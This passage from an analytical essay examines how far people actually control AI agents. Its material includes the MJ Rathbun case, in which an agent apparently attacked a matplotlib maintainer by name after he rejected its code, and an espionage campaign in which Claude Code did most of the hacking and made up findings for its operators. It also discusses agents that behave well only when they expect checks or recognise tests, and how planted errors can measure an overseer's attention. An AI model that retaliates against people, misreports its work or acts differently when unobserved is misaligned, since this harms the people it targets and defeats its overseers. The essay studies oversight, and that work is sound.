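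An owner's habits also show up in the timing of an agent's posts. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found daily cycles that follow the operators' time zones. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites that finding as a sign that human operators often trigger posts, but the cycles may equally occur because owners close their laptops at night. The daytime rise is modest in the longer record of *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*.

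### MJ Rathbun

In February 2026 the question arose about a single account, MJ Rathbun, which presented itself as an AI agent. It submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project was keeping that task for human newcomers. The account then attacked him by name in a blog post, accusing him of prejudice against AI, searching his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, and speculating that he felt threatened. It later posted an apology.

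Shambaugh investigated the attack in a series of posts that began with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). He eventually estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted alone, a 20% chance that its operator had directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an agent.

The account's activity log is the main evidence against a human impostor. The account worked without a break for more than two days, and the attack appeared several hours into that stretch. Security practitioners interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cite a similar case, a coding agent active for 56 hours straight, as the clearest current example of a non-human pattern. They doubt this sign will stay reliable, because an operator can tell an agent to keep office hours and take lunch breaks. Shambaugh was right not to rule out an impostor, since people had been posing as agents on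 Moltbook just days earlier.

The log is much weaker evidence that the operator didn't direct the attack. An agent can work for two days without a break and still receive a one-line message telling it to retaliate, and that message would leave no public trace. Two facts suggest that the agent acted alone. It had been routinely blogging about its work, and the attack followed directly from the rejection.

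The operator then came forward anonymously in a post on the agent's blog. According to the post, the agent was an experiment to see whether an AI could contribute to scientific software. Scheduled reminders prompted it to look for projects, submit code and write about it, and the operator mostly answered its messages in five to ten words. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. That denial carries little weight, because someone who had ordered the attack would probably deny it too. The post's other details are more useful, since they include the text of the personality file and some unflattering admissions by the operator.

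A person might have written the post, configured the agent's personality, or left the agent running, and the question "Did the agent act alone?" does not distinguish between these. Shambaugh's 75% figure is about the writing. If the operator's account is true, no person chose the target, the argument or the words.

The operator configured at least part of the agent's personality. According to the personality file, the agent was a programming god, should have strong opinions, and should not back down when it was right. Nothing in the file mentioned Shambaugh or suggested attacking anyone. The operator couldn't say which lines the agent had added or changed, but guessed that some had gradually changed after the agent was connected to Moltbook. Such a file can make a hostile post more likely without anyone choosing that outcome. A tester could measure this effect by restarting the agent many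 times from the moment of the rejection, with and without the file, and counting the attacks. But a proper replay would need the operator's records of which model was running and what it had read, which outsiders don't have.

Leaving the agent running was the operator's decision alone. The operator could have read the blog or switched the agent off, and by the same account responded to the criticism only by telling it to act more professionally. None of this is visible in the attack itself, which would read the same whether the operator was asleep, watching with approval, or dictating. (Whether the operator has to answer for it is a separate matter.)

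### The 2025 espionage campaign

In *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic claimed that an AI agent had acted with a very high degree of autonomy. It reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, such as scanning networks, writing attack code and sorting stolen data. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation.

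Those few decisions were the important ones. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go further in, and decided what data to take. Someone can do little of the work and still have much of the control, as a property developer decides where a building goes and whether it is built without laying any bricks. By Anthropic's description, people could start, redirect or end each operation, and Claude controlled many of the steps in between.

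The attackers probably had less control than a list of their approvals suggests, because they relied on Claude's reports. Anthropic noted that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. An attacker who approves the next phase based on a false report misunderstands what he is approving. Anthropic treated these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, since somebody had to check the results.

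Outsiders could verify very little of this. Anthropic had records of what the attackers typed and what Claude did, but it didn't publish them, name the victims or explain how it arrived at 80 to 90%. Several security researchers complained that the report also left out technical traces, such as internet addresses and samples of attack code, that would help other defenders look for the same group. Some suspected that the company was exaggerating what its product could do. After publication, Anthropic corrected one figure from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. No person could work at either pace by hand, so the correction hardly affects the case for automation. It also doesn't show who made the decisions, which outsiders could establish only from the attackers' instructions to Claude.

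## Control that is held but not used

Someone has reserve control when they are able and ready to step in but never have a reason to. Because this kind of control produces no commands or corrections, even a complete record of the person's instructions would not show it. An observer can therefore easily miss it or wrongly assume that someone has it.

### Black and Jones

The best-known example comes from a philosophical argument about blame. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argues against the principle, hardly questioned at the time, that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently.

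In Frankfurt's example, a man called Black wants another man, Jones, to do something, say, sign a contract. Black would rather not reveal this, so he waits until Jones is about to decide. If Black sees that Jones is going to refuse, he will use a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to make sure that Jones decides to sign and does sign. Frankfurt suggests that Black might predict the decision from Jones's face, which has perhaps always twitched just before he decided one way and never before he decided the other. Jones decides to sign for his own reasons, and Black does nothing.

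Jones could not have avoided signing. Frankfurt thinks it would still be unreasonable to excuse him, because his inability to refuse played no part in his signing, and he would have done the same without Black. Frankfurt proposes a narrower principle that a person is not responsible if he acted *only* because he could not have done otherwise.

Frankfurt writes that what Jones does is not up to him, although it is in a way up to him whether he does it unaided or because of Black. The definition of control as an ability leads to much the same conclusion about who controlled whether Jones signed. Black could have made Jones sign whatever Jones was inclined to do, and he had that ability even while he only watched. Black's control was complete only if he could also have prevented Jones from signing, had he wanted to.

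Frankfurt adds that a machine, or even natural forces with no will behind them, could take Black's place. With natural forces in that role, Jones still can't avoid signing, but nobody else controls whether he does. So a person's lack of alternatives doesn't show that someone else controls him.

### Guidance without alternatives

Jones also seems to have some control, since he weighed the terms and moved the pen. Fischer (1999), in *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, calls this guidance control and contrasts it with regulative control, which requires real alternatives. He says that someone with only guidance control controls his behaviour without having control over it. Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who developed the distinction together, hold that moral responsibility requires only guidance control. On their account, someone guides an action if the process that produces it is his own and responds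 to reasons. For example, if the contract had contained a ruinous clause, Jones's own deliberation would have led him to reject it, and Black would have stepped in only after that.

The distinction is partly a matter of wording. Fischer accepted in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that responsibility need not require control, but later said that it requires one kind of control. If control is the ability to bring about a chosen state, Jones's guidance doesn't give him control over whether he signs, though that guidance may well be what matters for blaming him.

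An AI agent can be in a similar position. It may guide the work by choosing each command, reading the result and adjusting the next one, while an operator controls the outcome by standing ready to replace any command she dislikes.

### The twitch

Philosophers have long objected that Jones does have an alternative. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains this objection, known as the flicker of freedom. Black needs some early sign that Jones is about to refuse. Jones could have given that sign, even if it was only a twitch, so he had an alternative. If the objection is right, the principle that responsibility requires alternatives survives.

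The philosopher Carl Ginet made Jones's responsibility depend on several conditions, including that the sign was preventable. Loutensock, in *Ginet's Argument against Frankfurt Cases*, replies that this begs the question, because the dispute is about whether responsibility requires alternatives. The reply is fair, but Frankfurt's side has a similar problem. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that Frankfurt's story should not change the minds of people who already believe that responsibility requires alternatives. This criticism comes from a compatibilist, someone who thinks that free will is possible even if earlier causes determine everything, though Frankfurt's example is supposed to help compatibilists.

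The dispute matters less for control than for blame, because Jones cannot avoid signing the contract by twitching. At most, he can choose whether to sign it unaided or under the influence of a potion.

Black needs the twitch, however, because reserve control depends on a warning that arrives early enough to act on. Without the twitch, he would find out that Jones had refused only after Jones had left the room. He would still have his potions, but he could no longer guarantee a signature.

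### The master who never interferes

Jones doesn't know about Black, so he can't adjust his behaviour to suit him. But people often know that someone holds control over them in reserve. In *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit discussed a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. An onlooker sees a man who comes and goes as he pleases. Pettit argued that the slave is nevertheless unfree, because he does everything with the master's permission, which the master could withdraw at any time.

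The slave also has a reason to keep his master in a good mood. He may avoid a subject that annoys him or finish a job before being asked. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions, in which people work out how the powerful would respond and adjust in advance. If an employee drops a proposal because her director would reject it, the director never has to reject anything. The same would be true if the director had no opinion, or if the employee had thought of something better.

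People can also anticipate a reaction that would never come. A driver may slow down for an empty roadside box that once held a speed camera. The box influences her speed but gives the police no control over how fast she drives, because they would not notice or respond if she sped past.

### Congress and a quiet agency

Political scientists faced the same difficulty when they asked whether the US Congress controls federal agencies. In the 1970s, many believed it did not, because Congress rarely held oversight hearings, gave little thought to agencies' budgets and appointments, and often knew little about what agencies did.

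Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), replied that effective control would also produce few hearings. Committees could reward a cooperative agency through its budget, influence appointments before the formal hearings, and have their staff monitor agencies informally. They could save public investigations for agencies that got out of hand. The more effective this "club behind the door", the less often Congress has to use it. Rare hearings are therefore expected whether an agency is obedient or independent, and counting hearings alone cannot distinguish the two.

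Weingast and Moran looked for a case in which Congress's preferences had changed, and found one at the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. A Senate subcommittee that oversaw the commission lost most of its members after the 1976 election, and only two of the six senators on it in 1977 had served there before. Weingast and Moran measured senators' support for consumer activism by their ratings from the campaign group Americans for Democratic Action. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. In 1977 Congress was still criticizing the commission for moving too slowly. In 1979 senators publicly attacked it for going too far, and over the next two years Congress halted its most controversial investigations.

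The commission's choice of cases also varied with the subcommittee's preferences. From 1964 to 1976, a higher subcommittee rating was associated with a larger share of cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share under an older law that protected small businesses. *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (Weingast and Moran, 1983) formalizes this test between the two theories.

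The method is like turning a thermostat's dial to see whether the room's temperature changes, except that no experimenter turned the dial and other things changed over the same years. It still gives much better evidence than a count of hearings. The political scientist Terry Moe criticised the work in 1987. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, old student notes that carry a warning about their accuracy, he argued that President Nixon's appointees had made the commission activist while Congress merely went along. The clash of 1979 also fits poorly with a theory of close control, because the commission had differed with its new overseers for some time. Weingast and Moran blame proceedings that were already under way and perhaps a stubborn chairman, which is plausible but means that the subcommittee's control was slow.

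Rare hearings don't show that an agency is independent, but they don't show that Congress controls it either, because an agency that nobody controls may have just as few. *Executive Power in American Institutional Development* (Whittington and Carpenter, 2003) criticises scholars who had come to treat the lack of active oversight as a sign of success. Moe made a more general complaint, quoted in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025), that the theory that Congress controls agencies was "little more than an assertion" supported by a list of rewards and sanctions and their alleged effects. Inferring control from such a list is the vehicle fallacy. Barry Weingast acknowledged in *The congressional-bureaucratic system* (1984) that his view was extreme, and said he was using it mainly to show that the opposite extreme, in which agencies dominate, didn't fit the evidence.

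Whittington and Carpenter add another possibility, which they call acquiescence. Congress may see what officials are doing, dislike it, and still give way without objecting because the officials have power of their own, in which case its silence doesn't mean it is in control.

Recent studies disagree about how much congressional hearings change what agencies do. Ban and Hill looked at improper payments, meaning money that agencies should not have paid or paid in the wrong amount, because nearly everyone in Congress wants fewer of them. The rate of these payments fell in the years after an agency's officials testified about them, but only by about a tenth of what the government's budget office had called a success. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, concludes that hearings have a sizeable impact. Even a perfect measurement of the effect of hearings would miss most of the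 control Congress holds in reserve. Ban and Hill point out that agencies know Congress could call a hearing at any time, so their figures cover only what an actual hearing adds to that threat.

### Zero vetoes in 1,000 decisions

Suppose an overseer has approved all 1,000 of an AI agent's permission prompts, and her manager wants to know whether she controls what the agent does. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) argues that legislators who keep the power to reward and punish an agency have still abdicated if they can't tell its helpful actions from its harmful ones. By the same reasoning, the overseer's veto is of little use if she doesn't know which requests to refuse.

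Her record fits two very different stories. In one, she reads every prompt and the agent has never proposed anything bad. In the other, she approves everything unread. Either way, zero vetoes are certain:

$$\frac{P(0 \text{ vetoes} \mid \text{attentive overseer, faultless agent})}{P(0 \text{ vetoes} \mid \text{overseer never looks})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1.$$

A ratio of 1 leaves the manager's odds where they were. Another 10,000 approvals wouldn't help the manager either.

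The record does become informative if the manager knows from elsewhere how often the agent goes wrong. Suppose each request has a 0.5% chance of being bad. An attentive overseer catches a bad request with probability 0.9, an inattentive one catches it with probability 0.1, and neither vetoes a good one. The chance of no vetoes in 1,000 requests is then

$$(1 - 0.005 \times 0.9)^{1000} \approx 0.011$$

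for the attentive overseer and

$$(1 - 0.005 \times 0.1)^{1000} \approx 0.61$$

for the inattentive one. The clean record now favours inattention by about 55 to 1. But the manager often has no independent figure for the agent's errors, because finding them was the overseer's job.

A better approach is to plant some errors. The manager slips three bad requests in among the real ones, having made sure that they will do no harm if she approves them. If she catches all three,

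$$\frac{P(3 \text{ catches} \mid \text{attentive})}{P(3 \text{ catches} \mid \text{inattentive})} = \frac{0.9^3}{0.1^3} = 729.$$

The manager has learned far more from three planted requests than from 1,000 ordinary ones. Even if he had given her only a 1% chance of being attentive, he should now put it at about 88%. Two catches and a miss would have favoured attention by only 9 to 1, and three misses would have favoured inattention by 729 to 1.

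The figure of 729 depends on the three catches being independent. If all three requests arrive in one morning, when the overseer is alert, they may provide little more evidence than a single catch, which favours attention by 9 to 1. The planted requests must also be about as hard to spot as real ones. An overseer who stops a command to delete the whole database may still miss one that deletes the wrong 12 customers. The catch rates of 0.9 and 0.1 are invented for the example, and a manager would need measurements of how often people catch dangerous actions.

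An error that gets past the overseer also needs interpreting. She may not have looked, or, like Whittington and Carpenter's Congress, she may have seen the problem and let it through because her last veto led to an argument with the sales department. More training in spotting errors would not help in the second case.

If the manager then persuades her to pay more attention, vetoes may rise even though the agent is no worse. Ban and Hill similarly found that reported improper payments tended to go up in the year of a hearing, probably because officials were looking harder for them.

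If the planted requests never reach the agent's tools, the test shows that the overseer notices bad requests but not that her veto works. The manager should also have her refuse a few of the agent's own harmless requests, then check whether the agent carries them out anyway or gets the same result another way.

### Shared aims and expected checks

Suppose the overseer passes these tests and still finds nothing to veto in the agent's real work. The agent is evidently behaving well, at least in ways she can judge. It may share her aims, in the sense that it would act the same way if nobody were checking, or it may behave well only because it expects to be checked.

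Before introducing Black, Frankfurt describes a similar puzzle. Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. In one version, he panics, forgets his decision and acts purely out of fear. In another, he acts on his original decision, although the threat alone would have been enough to make him act. He does the same thing in both versions, and Frankfurt remarks that it would be very difficult for anyone to know exactly what had happened.

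An overseer who vetoes nothing still has some influence if the agent adjusts its behavior to the checks it expects, as Friedrich's rule describes. If the agent already shares her aims, she may have contributed nothing to the good results. Her oversight may therefore matter most with an agent she has less reason to trust. The difference between the two agents shows when the checks stop or the work becomes too complicated for her to judge. Lupia and McCubbins make the same point about legislators who can't tell officials' good actions from harmful ones. The results then depend entirely on whether the officials happen to share the legislators' goals.

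The obvious test is to remove the checks and keep watching in secret. This works only if the agent takes the checks to be gone, and current language models can often recognise tests. (Such a model need not be scheming. Its training may simply have made it more careful in situations that resemble tests.)

Suppose that an agent of the second kind misbehaves half the time when nothing suggests a check. A tester runs 100 trials, and in each there is a 5% chance that the agent detects no sign of one. The probability that it behaves well throughout is

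$$(1 - 0.05 \times 0.5)^{100} \approx 0.08.$$

If we assume, generously, that an agent sharing the overseer's aims never makes a mistake, it would behave well in all 100 trials. A clean result therefore favours shared aims by about 13 to 1. But if the agent recognises every trial as a test, both kinds of agent are certain to produce a clean result, and the ratio is again 1 to 1, however many trials the tester runs. The tester usually doesn't know how often the agent recognised the test, so she can't say how strongly a clean result favours shared aims.

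### Testing in varied conditions

A tester can still learn from varying the signs that someone will check the agent's work while keeping the task the same. The agent could be told in some runs that a reviewer reads the logs, and in others that nobody will look at them for a month. If it deletes records carelessly only in the second set of runs, something about those instructions affects its behaviour. The cause may not be the expected check, because added text can change more than a tester intends, as it did when GPT-4 refused a translation it had previously provided. The tester should therefore try several signs, such as a disabled log or a reviewer on holiday. If the agent behaves the same way in every condition, either the checks make no difference to it or it recognised all the conditions as tests.

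Bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour in these tests. If the agent repeatedly deletes records it was told to keep, but only when checks seem unlikely, the tester can reject the claim that it behaves equally well whether or not anyone checks. Good behaviour in any number of runs would not establish that claim for conditions she didn't test.

A tester can also change what the overseer wants, as the 1976 election changed what the Senate subcommittee wanted. Suppose the overseer has always had duplicate customer records deleted and now asks the agent to archive them instead. If the agent had merely happened to agree with the overseer, it would keep deleting them. If it switches to archiving, and switches back when the overseer changes her mind again, she can choose between at least two outcomes. This is direct evidence of control under the conditions of the test, though it doesn't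 show whether the agent complies because it shares her aims or because it expects to be checked.

The operator can also make tests harder to distinguish from work by placing checks that look like ordinary tasks at random among the real ones. If the agent can't tell which tasks are checks, it can't behave well only on those, so its record on the checks is good evidence about how it behaves on the rest. This holds for both kinds of agent, and for many purposes it is all the operator needs. But the evidence covers only the period when the checks continue and someone can still act on the results. It would not cover an agent that behaved well until nobody could correct it, the case that most worries people who study catastrophic risk.

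## Why people overestimate their control over AI systems

There is some reason to expect that an overseer who has approved 1,000 requests without a veto will overestimate how much she controls the agent. Psychologists call it an illusion of control when people believe that their actions affect an outcome more than they do. Ellen Langer introduced the term in *The Illusion of Control* (1975), which reported six experiments.

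In one of Langer's experiments, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some picked their own ticket, and others took the one the seller gave them. When the seller later asked what they would sell it for, those who had picked wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. In another experiment, people bet on drawing a higher card than an opponent. They staked about 16 cents a round against a nervous, awkward man and about 11 cents against a confident one. Langer proposed that people expect skill to pay off when a game of chance resembles a test of skill, for example because it involves choosing or competing. An AI system's permission prompt also asks for a choice, and the work usually goes well afterwards, so people may overestimate how much their choice controlled the result.

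The lottery result has not held up well. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with more than 10,000 people and found that choosing rarely made them think they were more likely to win. When it did, it was because some of them already believed the identical options were different. People may also ask a higher price for a ticket they picked because they would regret selling a winner. In *Keeping the Illusion of Control under Control*, Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) found that people who had a lot of control tended to underestimate it. So people may simply be bad at judging control, and those with almost none would mostly overestimate it because they can hardly guess too low.

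### Why frequent success misleads

What Barry called decisiveness, psychologists call the contingency, or ΔP. It is the chance of a good outcome with an action minus the chance without it:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{good outcome} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{good outcome} \mid \text{no action}).$$

If the two situations are otherwise alike, a ΔP of 0 means that the action makes no difference.

Suppose someone has 100 chances to press a button and presses it on 80 of them. The table compares a useless button in an easy setting with a useful button in a hard one.

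| Button | Pressed, good outcome | Pressed, bad outcome | Not pressed, good outcome | Not pressed, bad outcome | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Useful | 32 | 48 | 2 | 18 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |

If she remembers mainly the times when she pressed and things went well, she has 72 such memories of the useless button and 32 of the useful one. People do seem to judge roughly like this. In *Judgment of Contingency between Responses and Outcomes* (1965), Jenkins and Ward found that people's ratings of their own control followed the number of successes and had little to do with ΔP. Alloy and Abramson (1979) had students press or not press a button and watch whether a green light came on. When the light came on 75% of the time whatever they did, students who weren't depressed thought they had a good deal of control. At 25% they were much closer to the truth.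 (The paper is better known for its claim that depressed students judged more accurately, which has not replicated well.)

An overseer who answers every permission prompt is in a worse position to judge her control than these students, who could leave the button alone and see what the light did. If she is conscientious, she never spends a period approving everything unread, so the two "not pressed" columns of her table are empty.

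### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports how often people caught a planted error. Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier model that checks each proposed action and blocks any that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic wanted to know whether this was at least as safe as a typical user clicking through prompts.

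Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

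Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Using both the testers and the classifier would have been barely better than using the classifier alone. Testers stopped only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, while the classifier blocked 800 that a tester approved. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

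### What review adds when danger is rare

Most commands that an agent proposes are harmless, so a reviewer's successes are mostly not her doing. Let $d$ be the share of commands that are dangerous and $c$ the share of those that review catches. Assume that review never stops a harmless command, and count a stopped command as a good outcome. Then

$$\Delta P = \big[(1-d) + dc\big] - (1-d) = dc.$$

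Anthropic doesn't report $d$ for ordinary work. If it is 1%, the catch rates from the study give these results:

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands caught | Good outcomes | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 99.0% | 0 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 99.05% | 0.0005 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 99.136% | 0.00136 |
| Classifier | 89% | 99.89% | 0.0089 |
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 100% | 0.01 |

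In the average tester's row, 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous, and she stops between one and two of them. She approves the other eight or nine along with the 990 harmless ones, so about 99.1% of her approvals turn out well. If she had approved every command without reading it, 99.0% would have turned out well, so her high rate is little evidence that she is doing the job, though it would be natural for her to think it is.

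She would be unlikely to notice the difference from experience. By the usual statistical standards, telling 99.0% from 99.136% takes roughly 78,000 commands with review and another 78,000 without it. At 100 prompts a day, each half of the comparison would take more than two years. She would also have to recognise every bad outcome, and she may never learn of some, such as a leaked password.

The last row of the table is a warning about ΔP itself. Even a perfect reviewer scores only 0.01, because there is so little to prevent. A tiny ΔP therefore doesn't show that review is useless, particularly if one dangerous command in a thousand could delete a company's database. The psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed dividing ΔP by the room for improvement:

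$$\frac{\Delta P}{1 - P(\text{good outcome} \mid \text{no action})} = \frac{0.00136}{0.01} = 0.136.$$

This recovers the catch rate, which is the better measure of how well someone reviews. ΔP is more useful for predicting how misleading her experience will be, since it shows how little of her success comes from her.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic designed the comparison, chose the commands and reported the results. It ran the study to support a feature it was about to make the default, so it had a reason to want the prompts to look bad. Small design choices can't explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but the choice of commands could matter a good deal. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted in the company's own work. In the same post, the classifier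 blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so its high catch rate doesn't come from blocking nearly everything.

The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. A careful developer might approve a command in somebody else's test environment that she would reject in her own project. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

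Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the result could mean that everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven, or that one person in seven catches nearly all of them and the rest catch none. An employer would change the prompts in the first case and choose overseers more carefully in the second. The fall from 17% to 5% may also reflect differences between testers. Those who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the planted command would appear.

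The post's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and the flagged sessions aren't a random sample of the sessions in either mode.

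Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review Claude's high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice makes sense only if people review much better when they know a particular action matters. They may well, but the study didn't test this.

### Approval fatigue and the point of review

The earlier post uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and the August post reports 97%.

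A high approval rate, like an unused veto, proves little on its own. If 1% of commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99%, which is more than users approve now. Settings files are better evidence that people are tired of prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit practically any code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. Users who choose these settings know they are giving up a form of control.

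The decline within a session may have causes other than fatigue. A tester who has seen 50 harmless commands in a row has some evidence that the next one will be harmless too, so we would expect her to check it less carefully than the first. Either way, her approvals become weaker evidence of what she wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems allow for the possibility that repeated approval reflects fatigue rather than preference. Otherwise, a system that learns from her approvals might treat them as evidence that she is happy with everything.

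Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual actions. A user reviewing a plan has to judge whether the agent is about to do what she wants, and she is the best judge of that. At a permission prompt, she has to judge whether a line of code is safe, which may depend on an option she has never used. Reviewing the plan also gives her more control, because she can send the agent towards a different goal instead of only stopping a step. Still, plans may be wrong more often than commands, and rejecting one may be the normal way to ask for a small change. The rejection rates suggest that the stage at which people review the agent's work matters, but they don't show that people catch a larger share of bad plans than of bad commands.

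Other studies give some support to reviewing an agent's work earlier in the process. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they did much of their oversight before the agent produced anything, by setting limits and planning the work with it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people who checked an agent's work afterward from a record of its actions, and found that the agent's built-in assumptions and the users' changing standards of correctness both made checking harder.

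Working step by step can also give people control, if the steps are meaningful to them. The agent in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) divides its work into steps that users can inspect and change in the spreadsheet itself. Users found errors that a review at the end would have missed, and they felt that they co-owned the result. The errors they found are better evidence of control than the feeling of co-ownership, because Langer would have expected people to feel more in charge after taking part, whether or not they had changed anything.

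### Feeling in control and catching errors

Studies from outside AI companies also find that people miss a lot, though usually less than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through one day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second group did this only for actions that a model passed on to them, including all 7 that went too far. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money.

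The group that approved or rejected every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. That is far above 13.6%, but the prompts were in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third should have been refused. Whether some actions counted as overreach also depended on personal preference. For example, most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight, and it would be harsh to call that a failure of oversight.

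The rule-writers blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved the overreach two-thirds of the time when the assistant asked. Yet people in all three groups reported high control, with no reliable difference between the groups. Each participant saw only one design, so they could not compare designs. A manager who asked these people how much control they had would not have learned which design protected them best.

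In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured confidence and success on the same task. They gave 36 people six short Python problems to solve with a coding agent. In two of them, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the supplied checks didn't detect. In one, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

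Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't, so their confidence barely indicated whether they had missed one.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory checks, but in 23 cases the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its own work. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed the billing error at once, because the balance should have been zero. In 5 cases, participants ran a test that revealed the defect but misread the result. Generic checks probably contribute most to the illusion of control, because they take effort and nearly always pass.

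A visible failure made people more careful, but a single success afterward may have undone most of the effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

People may also overestimate their control because they check an AI system's output carefully but not its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Reading the code won't reveal that the agent deleted a file or read a password while producing it. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying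 practices approved actions without close review more often, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents and face more approval requests. The results are self-reported, and the sample wasn't meant to be representative.

### Predicting how an AI will land

An overseer who could predict an agent's mistakes could review less and still stop the important ones. One experiment gives some reason to doubt that people know how well they can predict them. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) had 119 students play a video game in which they landed a spaceship between two flags. The students then watched landings by a human player and by an AI, each stopped half to three-quarters of the way through, and guessed whether each would succeed.

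The students correctly predicted the outcome of about 67% of the human's landings and 58% of the AI's. Since 60% of the landings succeeded, someone who always guessed "success" would have done slightly better on the AI than the students did, though the students didn't know that rate and got no feedback. The AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide in along the ground, while people usually tried to steady the ship over the middle first. Telling the students which pilot was the AI made no difference.

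The students didn't notice the gap, and thought they had predicted both pilots about equally well. Their average estimate of their own accuracy was close to the truth for the AI and a little too low for the human, so they weren't quite overconfident about the AI. Overconfidence appeared among the better players. Each extra 10 percentage points of success at landing the ship was associated with about 2 points more confidence in predicting others, but not with better predictions.

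The AI was a small network trained for one game, very different from a language model. Agents that write and explain themselves in ordinary language may be easier to predict, or may only seem easier. The result about skill carries over best, because being good at a task doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting how a very different performer will fail at it.

### Experienced users

The evidence so far suggests that people monitor agents less well the longer they do it, but usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026 complicates this. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about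 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it would be a sensible way to supervise, because someone who no longer has to approve every step may have more attention for the few moments that matter. If control is an ability, she could have more control even though she exercises it less often.

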